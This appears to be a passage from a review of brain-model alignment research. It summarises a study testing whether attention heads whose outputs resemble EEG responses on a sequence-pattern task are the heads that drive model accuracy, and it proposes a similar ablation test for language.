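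Researchers also disagree about how much similarity a match implies. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models and brains may share computations as well as representations. Mahowald and colleagues conclude only that the two sets of representations correspond to some degree, and do not claim that the correspondence is one-to-one. The second view fits the evidence better, since fixed word vectors, which ignore context, predict brain activity so well.

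A match between brain recordings and part of a model does not show that the model depends on that part. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, using a task that does not involve language. People saw sequences that followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and had to work out the next symbol (here, B) while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. For every pair of patterns, the researchers measured how differently the brain responded to the two, then looked for attention heads whose outputs differed in a similar way. They also estimated how much each head contributed to the right answer by copying its output on a normal prompt into the model's run on a scrambled one.

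Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the ranking of heads by contribution to the answer was almost unrelated to their ranking by match to the brain, with an average correlation of 0.02. Zeroing the heads that contributed most lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than zeroing random heads. For the heads that best matched the brain, this difference was at most 13 points, and reaching it required zeroing twice as many heads. One group of heads attended mostly to the symbol that occurs once in a sequence, and this attention followed shifts in where people looked. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy less on average than zeroing random ones.

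Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, so the brain ranking must be noisy, which would weaken its relation to any other measure. Zeroing the heads that matched the brain still did more harm than zeroing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the match was not meaningless. For language, one could similarly rank a model's units by how well each predicts activity in the language network, zero the highest-ranked ones, and compare the damage to grammar with the damage from zeroing the units that the localizer selects.
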